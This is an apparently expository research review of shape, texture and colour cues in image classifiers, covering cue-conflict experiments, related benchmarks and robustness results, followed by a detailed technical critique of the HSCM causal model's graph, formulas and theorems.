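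A network's reliance on an attribute does not show that the attribute defines the class or will predict the label in other domains. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, analysed a network trained on a collection of vehicle images. It recognised military vehicles mainly by colour, because every military vehicle in the collection was green. Green paint does not make a vehicle military, and the cue would fail on vehicles painted for the desert. Shape helps to define what people call an elephant, but the relation between measured shape and label can still shift between photographs and cartoons, because a cartoonist may change the animal's proportions.

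### Cause or part of the definition

A structural causal model treats a cause and its effect as separate variables, so that someone could in principle set one and observe the other. This describes some classes poorly. A triangle is by definition a figure with three straight sides, so having three straight sides does not cause a figure to be a triangle. The relation is stable because of what the word means, not because of a causal mechanism.

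An annotator's label is different from the class itself. If an annotator looks at a picture and types "triangle", the drawn sides cause the label. Whether shape is a cause therefore depends on which causal graph describes how the images were labelled. Three examples show that the other attributes can have the same status as shape.

An animal's ancestry determines whether it is a zebra. A zebra's genes produce both its shape and its stripes, so both are effects of the class, and a zebra dyed brown is still a zebra. For an annotator who sees only photographs, both attributes are causes of the label, since the annotator would label a horse-like shape without stripes "horse". Which attribute matters more for classification depends on the other classes in the dataset. Ge and colleagues point out that texture separates a zebra from a horse, while shape separates a zebra from a car painted with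 zebra stripes. The benchmark PACS contains horses but no zebras, so treating texture as irrelevant is easier there than in a dataset with both animals.

The assumption that shape determines the label and colour is incidental is backwards for judging whether fruit is ripe. A tomato changes colour as it ripens but hardly changes shape, so colour is the informative feature. Colour is an effect of ripening, but it is also a cause of the label if someone sorts the fruit by eye, and part of the label's definition if a grading rule specifies a shade. Colour may still be unstable, since some varieties are yellow when ripe and warm lighting can make an unripe tomato look redder.

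A skin lesion's outline, colour and surface pattern are all effects of the disease. They do not cause the label if it comes from a biopsy, but all of them may if it comes from a doctor who examines the photograph. Colour also varies with the camera and the patient's skin, so it can be both diagnostic and unstable. Removing it would make a classifier more robust to a new camera but would also discard useful evidence, the same trade-off as with the brightness of the patch on a scan.

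### Which cue wins in a conflict

The idea that networks depend too much on texture comes largely from one experiment. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard type of image classifier at the time. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's 3D form, and texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a picture full of bottles is a texture, even though a single bottle is not.

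The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but this may have been only because they had trained on photographs and such pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, using only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

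Ten people saw each image briefly and chose a category. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape category in 95.9% of these decisions, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaces each photograph's texture. The network's shape bias rose to 81%, so the architecture does not prevent it from using shape.

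The low scores also depend on how the test images were made. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) trained small networks on synthetic pictures that each combined two features, such as a blue circle, a triangle or a wavy pattern. The researchers then tested the networks on combinations of features from different classes. The more pixels a feature covered, the more often the network predicted its class. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture. Networks also predicted a feature's class less often if the feature varied more, resembled a feature of another class or was missing from some of the training pictures.

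In the cue-conflict images, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff edited these images and tested the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each version:

| Change to the test images | Shape bias | Images classified by either cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% |
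| Blank background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Blank background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Blank background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Blanking the background moved the network from a clear texture bias to a clear shape bias without changing any of its weights. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because the network recognised neither cue in many of the images. Geirhos and colleagues had also filled silhouettes with texture on a blank background and still found a texture bias, though a weaker one. Wolff and Wolff attribute the different results to contours inside the object, such as the edge of a cat's leg against its body, which style transfer preserves and a filled silhouette lacks.

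### Removing one cue at a time

Images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but not how much it relies on either cue in an ordinary photograph, where the cues agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured this reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording the remaining accuracy.

To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel, which they call local shape. To reduce texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour they converted the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the same 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original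 images:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. It still performed fairly well when large pieces of the object were out of place. So "shape" in these results mostly means the contours of parts, not the object's whole outline. Better training more than doubled the 28% figure with the same basic architecture.

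The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it appears in the table, because one edit removes more of its cue than the other. In a check on 800 ImageNet images, the bilateral filter left 52% of the original texture by the researchers' measure, whereas shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape. A model will usually seem to depend less on a cue that is half removed than on one that is mostly removed. Shuffling also adds false edges between the squares, which account for some of the drop in score but not most of it. When Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of a shuffled 8 × 8 grid onto an intact image, the standard ResNet-50's score fell to 54%, whereas the full shuffle lowered it to 7%.

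These findings do not contradict the original cue-conflict result, as a small example shows. Let $s$ be 1 if the shape supports the correct class, −1 if it supports a wrong one and 0 if it is missing, and define $t$ in the same way for texture. Suppose a classifier is correct whenever

$$s + 2t > 0$$

On an ordinary photograph the sum is 3. It falls to 1 without texture and to 2 without shape, so the classifier is correct in all three cases and either cue alone is enough. On an image with the right shape and the wrong texture, the sum is −1, and the classifier always chooses the texture class. Its shape bias is therefore zero, even though removing texture from ordinary photographs does not reduce its accuracy.

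The two tests therefore correspond to different changes of domain. The example classifier would recognise a pencil sketch of an elephant, which has little texture, but would misclassify a knitted elephant, which has a misleading one. A low score on cue conflict predicts errors on knitted elephants, but is little evidence of how well a classifier will recognise sketches.

Burgert and colleagues also applied their edits to other kinds of images, using ResNet-50 networks trained with the same simple augmentations. Results on five medical datasets were mixed, but removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on most of them (one contains only greyscale X-rays). On five sets of aerial and satellite images, removing colour lowered accuracy, and reducing texture lowered it substantially on every set, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas that have a typical surface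 pattern but no fixed outline. In both fields, shuffling the squares lowered accuracy less than it did on ordinary photographs.

A method that fixes shape as the only cause would thus discard cues that networks in these fields use heavily. It might not generalise worse, however, because a useful cue may be unstable. The colour of a tissue slide, for example, depends on the stain as well as the tissue. Even a network trained on ImageNet, which depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 classes, depended unusually little on local shape in some classes, including zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall.

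### Showing one cue alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, test what a network can do with only one cue. They built their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, in response to several flaws they found in the cue-conflict images.

Style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly. Contours often survive in what is supposed to be texture, and one cue can hide the other, as when elephant skin makes a keyboard unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in such images. The participants identified the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed little with each other on texture, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

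These figures suggest that people may have chosen shape so often in the 2018 experiments partly because they could not tell what the texture was. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another ten people to ignore shape and report only the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers concluded that people find shape extremely hard to ignore, but unrecognisable textures would produce much the same result. Burgert and colleagues add that the participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have drawn attention to shape.

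Kim and colleagues also object to the shape bias score. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also considers only a short list of categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" is not on the list, the procedure records "cat".

REFINED-BIAS contains 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. For the shape images, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Sixty-six people recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

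The new metric uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all the classes that the network knows:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class ranks first, second and tenth for three images, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$. The benchmark reports separate sensitivities for shape and texture, along with a preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

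A standard ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568). BagNet-9, which is limited to windows of 9 × 9 pixels, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected if the images separate the cues well.

The separate scores show changes that a ratio hides. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels. A strong version of it raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%, but lowered its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS from 0.56 to 0.43. The network had become worse at recognising shapes, and its shape bias rose because its recognition of the stylised textures fell even more.

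REFINED-BIAS also has limits. It scores shape and texture on different classes, so it can show that a network recognises an hourglass by its contours and a strawberry by its surface, but not which cue the network would use for a strawberry when both are present. The result also depends on choosing classes with an obvious dominant cue. On other classes, four families of training methods expected to strengthen reliance on shape had no statistically significant effect on cue preference. The shape images, white contours on black, are also unlike photographs, a problem Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to avoid. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs still rank the correct class first for 46% of these images, compared with 4% for shapes in the cue-conflict images when all classes are allowed.

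They object that the edits by Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture, that the measure based on these edits still depends on ratios, and that it fails a test of validity. For this test, they took networks trained with the same four families of methods. On REFINED-BIAS, each family significantly increased the preference for shape. The measure based on the edits did not reproduce this pattern, and it did not show the expected shift even for methods that explicitly reward shape recognition.

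The objection about low-level texture is sound, and Burgert and colleagues say that their filter leaves some texture behind. The validity test is weaker because it assumes that the training methods changed the networks as intended, which is what a benchmark should test. The objection to ratios applies only partly, because Burgert and colleagues divide accuracy after an edit by accuracy before it, but report each cue separately and never divide shape by texture. The two groups agree that a standard ResNet-50 does not depend mostly on texture, which is the main empirical question. As with the small classifier above, either cue is often enough on its own, so removing one causes a limited drop in accuracy even if the network follows texture when the two conflict.

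### The Humanoid Vision Engine

All these experiments probe ordinary networks from outside. Ge and colleagues instead built a classifier with a separate channel for each cue, the Humanoid Vision Engine. It first finds the main object and removes the background, and then makes three new images:

- **Shape:** another network estimates how far each point of the object is from the camera, which gives a depth map without colour or surface pattern.
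- **Texture:** the engine converts the object to greyscale, cuts it into square patches, keeps those that lie at least 99% inside the object and joins four of them at random.
- **Colour:** the engine scrambles the phases of the image's Fourier transform but keeps the amplitudes, which destroys the outlines.

A separate ResNet-18 learns to classify each kind of image. The researchers then freeze these three networks, join their features and train a small network on top to make the final decision. To estimate how much shape contributed to the score for class $k$, they compute

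$$S_s^k = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_s}\, V_s\right)$$

Here $V_s$ holds the shape features, $p^k$ is the predicted probability of the class, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The derivative measures how strongly the probability responds to a small change in a feature, and the product weights this by the size of the feature. The researchers repeat this calculation for texture and colour, average over images and express each contribution as a share of the total.

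For the main test, they picked three groups of ImageNet classes that they expected people to recognise mostly by shape, texture or colour. They also showed the extracted images to 109 people, who chose among the same classes with two example photographs of each in view. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy of the single-cue network and the second is that of the participants:

| Classes chosen for their | Shape image | Texture image | Colour image |
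|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90% / 90% | 84% / 49% | 71% / 17% |
| Texture (14 classes) | 64% / 33% | 81% / 40% | 65% / 11% |
| Colour (17 classes) | 70% / 32% | 73% / 20% | 82% / 47% |

In every row, both networks and people were most accurate with the cue that the researchers expected to matter most. Ge and colleagues conclude that the engine and people use similar cues for similar classes.

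The other cells show how much the cues overlap. On the classes chosen for shape, the texture network scored 84%, only 6 points below the shape network. The colour network scored 71%, where guessing would give about 8%. If texture and colour predict the class this well within one collection of photographs, a classifier's accuracy on that collection cannot show that it recognises objects by shape.

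Some of the overlap is real, since a class of objects often has a typical shape, material and colour. Some of it probably comes from the extractors. A patch from the side of a car can include the edge of a door, which is local shape. The colour image keeps all the amplitudes, which carry texture as well as colour, as in amplitude mixing. The depth map comes from a network that takes the original photograph as input, so errors in the map could depend on colour or surface pattern. The gap between networks and people also suggests that the extractors contribute to the overlap. People could name only 17% of the shape classes from the colour images, so the colour network must have used information that people do not see as an object's colour. The causal model of Tao and colleagues uses these extractors, so the overlap matters for its claims too.

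The gradient scores also do not reliably show which cues the engine needs. Ge and colleagues checked them by classifying images with one of the three cues left out. On the classes chosen for texture, shape received about 5% of the total contribution and texture about 62%. Yet leaving out shape lowered accuracy from 90% to 83%, almost as much as leaving out texture, which lowered it to 80%. On the classes chosen for shape, texture received nearly twice the contribution of colour (35% against 18%), but leaving out colour lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points and leaving out texture by only 3.

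A derivative describes the effect of a small change while everything else stays fixed, so it does not show whether the other cues could make up for one that disappears. Replacing the small network at the top with a simpler design raised texture's share on the texture classes from about 62% to 79%, though the order of the three cues stayed the same. The scores seem good enough to identify the leading cue in a group of classes, but their exact values depend on the network's design.

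### Does more shape bias make a network more robust?

If shape is the stable cue, networks that use it more should cope better with changed images. Geirhos and colleagues reported this benefit from training on Stylized-ImageNet, but in their results robustness does not closely follow shape bias. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet photographs. The average corruption error (lower is better) was 76.7 after ordinary training, 69.3 after training on ordinary and stylised images together, and 77.3 after training on stylised images alone.

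The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, yet it was no more robust on average than the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues later measured a shape bias of only 37% for the jointly trained network, which was the most robust of the three. A greater variety of training images would explain this ranking in robustness better than reliance on shape would.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested more directly whether shape bias explains the robustness, by comparing pretraining on stylised images with pretraining on edge maps. Stylised images increased both shape bias and robustness to corruption. Edge maps also increased shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness, which they should have done if shape bias were the reason stylised images helped.

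The relationship between shape bias and accuracy also depends on the kind of shift. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with different augmentations on two groups of altered images. As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on images with a changed style and fell on images with added noise. The paper advises against raising shape bias as a way to make models robust. A plausible reason for the difference is that noise breaks up the fine contours the networks depend on, while a change of style alters surfaces but leaves many contours intact.

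For domain generalisation, this suggests that emphasising shape should help more on PACS, where the domains are artistic styles, than on the noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Xu and colleagues' results with phase-only images only partly fit this, because networks trained on phase-only cartoons or paintings did worse on photographs. Information beyond contours can therefore be worth keeping even when domains differ in style.

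Training can change which cues a network uses. *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (2019) combined stylised images with a penalty on features that reveal whether an image is stylised, and increased shape bias and robustness. It did not reproduce the gain in accuracy on ordinary images that Geirhos and colleagues had reported. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), language guidance during training shifted decisions on cue-conflict images from texture towards shape.

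The training domain also affects how much a network relies on texture. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of near-infrared images for use in cars. Networks trained only on computer-generated images of car interiors relied more on texture than networks trained on real ones. Stylised training images generally moved them back towards shape, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the architecture and the type of augmentation. A causal graph that assigns shape a fixed role does not predict these differences, because it describes how images get their labels, while a network's reliance on shape or texture also depends on its training data and how it learned.

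## A causal model built from colour, texture and shape

The Humanoid-inspired Structural Causal Model (HSCM), which Tao and colleagues published in October 2025, builds the special role of shape into a classifier. It turns each photograph into separate colour, texture and shape images, applies random edits to them, such as added noise, and trains a network to classify the object from all three. Tao and colleagues describe the procedure as a causal intervention and support it with a causal graph, a formula for causal effects and two theorems.

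### The graph

The graph has six variables: the image $X$, its colour $C$, texture $T$ and shape $S$, the label $Y$, and a hidden context $Z$, such as the fact that most photographs of pet cats show them indoors.

$$Z \to \{X, C, T\}, \qquad X \to \{C, T, S\}, \qquad \{C, T, S\} \to Y$$

Tao and colleagues assume that shape is stable, so their graph has no arrow from $Z$ to $S$. They drew the graph by hand, guided by ideas about human vision, and no experiment compares it with a different graph. If cartoonists change the proportions of animals, for example, the graph needs an arrow from $Z$ to $S$.

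The arrows from the image to its attributes describe a computation, in which the program takes a photograph and calculates a colour image from it. The equations for the data run the other way:

$$X = f_Y(C, T, S) + \varepsilon$$

Here the class and the attributes produce the photograph, as when red paint makes a car look red to a camera. Either direction is reasonable alone, but together they form a loop from $X$ to $C$ and back, which the paper's formula for the joint distribution rules out. The two directions also give an intervention on colour two meanings. Repainting the car changes the photograph, so it could change the input to all three branches of the network, whereas swapping the colour image inside the program leaves the other two branches unchanged.

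$Y$ is ambiguous too. It is the prediction in the description of the graph but the true class in the equations. There is confounding to remove only if $Y$ is the true class, because the network gives the same prediction for an image however that image came about.

The equations also allow the distribution of colour and texture within each class to change between domains, but keep that of shape fixed. Predictions from shape can still change if the classes become more or less common. Suppose 90% of horses and 10% of dogs have a long-legged outline in every domain. If the two animals are equally common, an animal with a long-legged outline is a horse with probability 0.9. If only one animal in ten is a horse, the probability is 0.5.

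### Three images from one photograph

To make the colour image, HSCM keeps the amplitudes $\mathcal A$ of the photograph's Fourier transform and replaces the phases with random values $\Phi$:

$$x_c = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal A(x)\, e^{i\Phi}\big)$$

This destroys the outlines. The result keeps the texture statistics but changes the distribution of pixel colours, as an example with two rows of four grey pixels shows. Tao and colleagues incorrectly write that it keeps the original colour distribution.

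The rows (2, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0) both contain two bright and two dark pixels. Apart from its average, the first row is a single wave that alternates at every pixel. New phases can only shift this wave, so the result is (2, 0, 2, 0) or (0, 2, 0, 2), both with narrow stripes. The second row's wave is four pixels long, and new phases can turn the row into (2.41, 1, −0.41, 1), which contains values that the original did not. A network could therefore tell the two "colour images" apart by the width of their stripes, although the original rows contain the same shades.

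The phases also record which colours occur together. A red pixel beside a green one has values (2, 0) in the red channel and (0, 2) in the green. The Humanoid Vision Engine of Ge and colleagues, from which HSCM takes the idea, adds the same random phase to every channel, which at most swaps the two pixels. HSCM's formula instead replaces the old phases, so if both channels receive the same new ones, both can become (2, 0), which is a yellow pixel beside a black one.

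Ge and colleagues also tried a colour histogram, which records how much of each colour an image contains but not its pattern. It worked less well than phase scrambling, perhaps partly because their histogram used only 27 colours. But we would also expect this result if the scrambled images were useful partly because of their texture.

For texture, HSCM converts the photograph to greyscale and cuts it into squares. It compares the squares using a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side, then joins four of them into a new image. This is meant to avoid squares that are too alike, but the printed rule keeps a square when its similarity to another exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3. HSCM does not require the squares to lie inside the object, as the Humanoid Vision Engine does, so they can include background and parts of the object's outline.

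For shape, HSCM divides the photograph into objects and uses a pretrained network with Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the regions that most raised the network's score for a class. The Humanoid Vision Engine uses these steps only to find the object, and takes the shape from a depth map. Tao and colleagues describe no step that removes the object's colour and texture, so a cut-out that keeps its original pixels would still show both. Even a plain silhouette could depend on texture, because the pretrained network may use texture to find the object, but the causal graph has no arrow from texture to shape.

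A self-attention classifier then combines the features of the three images, using weights it computes from those features. It can rely on colour whenever colour predicts the label in the training data.

### Sixteen edits and their weights

HSCM uses 16 edits. Ten change colour (including brightness, contrast, sharpness and inversion), two change texture (two kinds of noise) and four change shape (two shears, rotation and flipping). HSCM takes these edits, and most of the method around them, from META, which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*. META applies the edits to whole photographs instead of separate attribute images.

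An edit that the program picks at random has no connection with the label, so it cannot be a confounder, although Tao and colleagues treat it as one. The real confounder is the scene. As with amplitude mixing, none of the listed edits produces an image of a giraffe outside the savannah.

For each edit $k$ and training image $x_i$, the program measures how much the edit changes the network's prediction $\hat y$, averaged over several strengths $\theta$ of the edit:

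$$a_{i,k} = \hat y(x_i) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|} \sum_{\theta \in \mathcal M} \hat y\big(G_k(x_i; \theta)\big)$$

$G_k$ applies the edit, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of strengths. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original image, 0.5 on average after added noise and 0.85 after a change of brightness. The effects on that class are 0.4 and 0.05. A small network turns the effects into scores, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $w_{i,k}$ that add up to 1. If the scores equalled the effects, the weights would be 0.59 and 0.41.

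Each edit also has its own mapping $M_k$, which learns to undo the edit's effect on the features. The loss rewards correct classification and penalises the distance

$$\Big\lVert f(x_i) - \sum_k w_{i,k}\, M_k\big(f(\hat x_i^{\,c})\big) \Big\rVert_2$$

where $f(x_i)$ holds the features of the original photograph and $\hat x_i^{\,c}$ is the edited colour image. A similar penalty applies to texture. Both penalties push the colour and texture branches to reproduce the features of the *whole* photograph, including its shape. So the loss does not help to keep the branches separate, and their separation depends entirely on how well the extractors remove the other attributes.

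Each edit is a genuine intervention on the network's input, so its measured effect shows how sensitive the network is to that edit. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the weight for Gaussian noise grew as they added more of that noise to a test image. The weights can therefore detect a change that is on the list of edits. A new drawing style is not on the list, but the weights must still add up to 1, so the method has to describe the style as a mixture of noise, brightness and the other edits.

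HSCM also changes the set of edits during training. If the loss has fallen by more than a threshold since the last round, the program removes the edit with the largest effect. Otherwise it removes one at random. The threshold shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training. The rule as printed never restores an edit, so if removals carry over between rounds, the ten colour edits are gone after ten rounds.

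The treatment of shape is inconsistent. The list includes four shape edits, but the graph has no confounder for shape, and the total loss contains only an ordinary classification term for the shape branch. Chen and colleagues left out rotation and flipping for the digit datasets because these can change which digit an image shows, but Tao and colleagues mention no such exception.

### The back-door formula

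To remove the influence of $Z$, Tao and colleagues use back-door adjustment, a standard way to calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data. With $x$ for the colour image and $z$ for the values of its confounder, their printed formula is

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x)$$

The correct formula, which Javidian and Valtorta give in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*, has a different weight:

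$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

Back-door adjustment requires a set of variables $Z$ that $X$ does not affect and that blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X$. It sums $P(y \mid x, z)$ over $z$, weighted by $P(z)$. If the weight is $P(z \mid x)$ instead, the sum equals the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$, by the law of total probability, and removes no confounding.

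For example, let $Z=1$ if a photograph comes from a desert and 0 if it comes from grassland, $X=1$ if it is mostly sand-coloured, and $Y=1$ if it shows a camel. Half the photographs come from the desert. Of these, 90% are sand-coloured and 80% show a camel. In grassland the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each place, colour and camels are unrelated, so tinting a photograph has no effect on whether it shows a camel.

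Among sand-coloured photographs, 90% come from the desert. Among the others, 10% do. The two formulas give these chances of a camel:

| | Printed formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sand-coloured | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Not sand-coloured | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 |

The printed formula makes colour look like a strong cause of the label "camel". The correct formula gives the same result for both colours, because colour has no effect.

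The printed formula may be correct on a charitable reading. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) derives the correct formula through a step that also contains the probability of $Z$ given $X$, but in the graph after the intervention. The intervention has cut the link between $Z$ and $X$ there, so the two weights are equal. They are also equal if $Z$ stands for random edits, because the program chooses those without regard to the image. In that case the printed formula is correct, but it adjusts for the edits and not for the desert. Adjusting for the desert requires knowing which photographs come from it, and HSCM treats the context as unobserved.

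The formula for the whole model has a more basic problem. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability of class $y$ given the colour image and its confounder, $p_T(y)$ the same for texture, and $p_S(y)$ the probability given shape. The effect of the whole image is then supposed to be

$$p_C(y) + p_T(y) + p_S(y)$$

This adds three probabilities. If each branch gives "camel" 0.8 and "cow" 0.2, the totals are 2.4 and 0.6. Dividing by three would give valid probabilities, but it still wouldn't be back-door adjustment, which averages over the values of a confounder, not over attributes of an image. To get the sum, Tao and colleagues assume, for example, that $P(X_c \mid Z_t) = 0$, where $X_c$ is the colour image and $Z_t$ is the confounder of texture. They call this independence, but independence means that $P(X_c \mid Z_t) = P(X_c)$.

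Because of these errors, the argument that the program's output is a causal effect no longer holds. The errors do not invalidate the accuracy figures, because the program makes its predictions with the self-attention classifier, without computing either formula.

### Two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns a classifier trained on the source domain. It asserts that there is always some target domain in which this classifier has a higher loss than a guess based only on how common each class is:

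$$L_{\text{target}}\big(p_{\text{source}}(Y \mid X)\big) - L_{\text{target}}\big(p_H(Y)\big) > 0$$

The proof first shows that a classifier trained on $H$, a specially constructed domain, never does worse than the guess, so its difference is at most zero. The second step is an argument that the source classifier and the $H$ classifier are the same. Together, these steps imply that the source classifier's difference is also at most zero in every domain, which contradicts the theorem.

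The inequality and much of the proof closely match those in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2022), where they make sense. There the inequality is an assumption about how varied the domains are, and it applies only to classifiers trained on data where a hidden attribute such as colour is correlated with the label. Wang and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained on balanced data, in which the attribute and the label are independent, has the lowest worst-case loss.

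An example shows why the inequality has to be an assumption. With two equally common classes, guessing has a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Suppose colour indicates the right class 90% of the time in training, and a classifier gives the class indicated by colour a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.33 in training and 2.08 in a domain where colour is right only 10% of the time, so the inequality holds for this classifier if such a domain exists. A classifier that uses shape in the same way, with shape equally reliable in training, has a loss of 0.33 in every domain where shape stays that reliable, so the inequality fails.

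The step that equates the two classifiers is valid in Wang and colleagues' proof because they apply it only to domains that are already balanced. HSCM's proof applies it to the source domain, which is unbalanced because colour and label are correlated. Wang and colleagues create balance by estimating the hidden attribute, then grouping images that have different labels but similar values of a score based on that attribute. HSCM does no such balancing, so even a corrected theorem would not apply to it.

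Theorem 2 is supposed to show that HSCM can identify the true causal graph. It considers linear equations with Gaussian noise, $X = XB + N$, where $X$ is now a table with one column per variable and $B$ holds the strengths of the arrows. The proof compares two estimates of column $j$ of $B$, one with weights $W$ on the training examples and one without:

$$\hat\beta_j^{\,W} = (X^\top W X)^{-1} X^\top W x_j, \qquad \hat\beta_j = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top x_j$$

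It concludes that the two estimators approach the same value as the data grow, but both could approach the wrong graph.

The printed estimates carry no information about the graph. The theorem does not allow a variable to have an arrow to itself, but the proof drops this condition and predicts $x_j$ from all of $X$, which includes $x_j$. The best prediction of $x_j$ is then $x_j$ itself, so both formulas return 1 for variable $j$ and 0 for all the others, whatever the weights and however little data there is, as long as the inverses exist.

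Even a correct proof would not change the fact that different graphs can produce the same data. Let $A$ have variance 1 and let $B = A + N$, where $N$ also has variance 1. Then $B$ has variance 2, and the covariance of $A$ and $B$ is 1. To reverse the arrow, let $B$ have variance 2 and let $A = B/2 + M$, where $M$ has variance 0.5. The variances and the covariance are the same, and for Gaussian variables with mean zero they determine the whole distribution. Without a further assumption, the two graphs are therefore impossible to distinguish with any amount of data.

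*Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2012) proves that the graph can be identified if all variables have the same noise variance. In the example, this assumption would select the first graph, whose noise variances are both 1, over the second, whose noise variances are 2 and 0.5. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) proves that a weaker condition on the variances and the strengths of the arrows is enough. HSCM's theorem allows unequal variances but states no such condition.

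Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Differentiable Causal Discovery via Adaptive Sample Reweighting*, state almost the same theorem for a method that searches for graphs. They explain that identifiability comes only from the assumptions of the method to which their weighting is added. Tao and colleagues drew HSCM's graph in advance, so HSCM does not search for one. Its weights also differ from those in the theorem because they divide attention among the edits of a single image. They add up to 1 for every image, so they do not make one training image count more than another.

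### Accuracy

Tao and colleagues report the highest average accuracy for their method in every comparison. CIRL, the method of Lv and colleagues, comes second in two of them.

| Test | Next-best method | HSCM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, train on three domains, ResNet-18 | META, 87.00% | 87.74% | 0.74 |
| PACS, train on three domains, ResNet-50 | CIRL, 90.12% | 91.06% | 0.94 |
| Office-Home, train on three domains | CIRL, 67.12% | 67.79% | 0.67 |
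| PACS, train on one domain | META, 69.86% | 71.78% | 1.92 |
| Digits, train on MNIST | META, 78.82% | 81.32% | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10-C, train on clean images | META, 89.15% | 93.01% | 3.86 |

The tables give one number per result, with no spread across training runs. Results for the same method on PACS can differ by one or two points between laboratories, so leads of less than a point are weak evidence. The larger leads come from training on a single domain.

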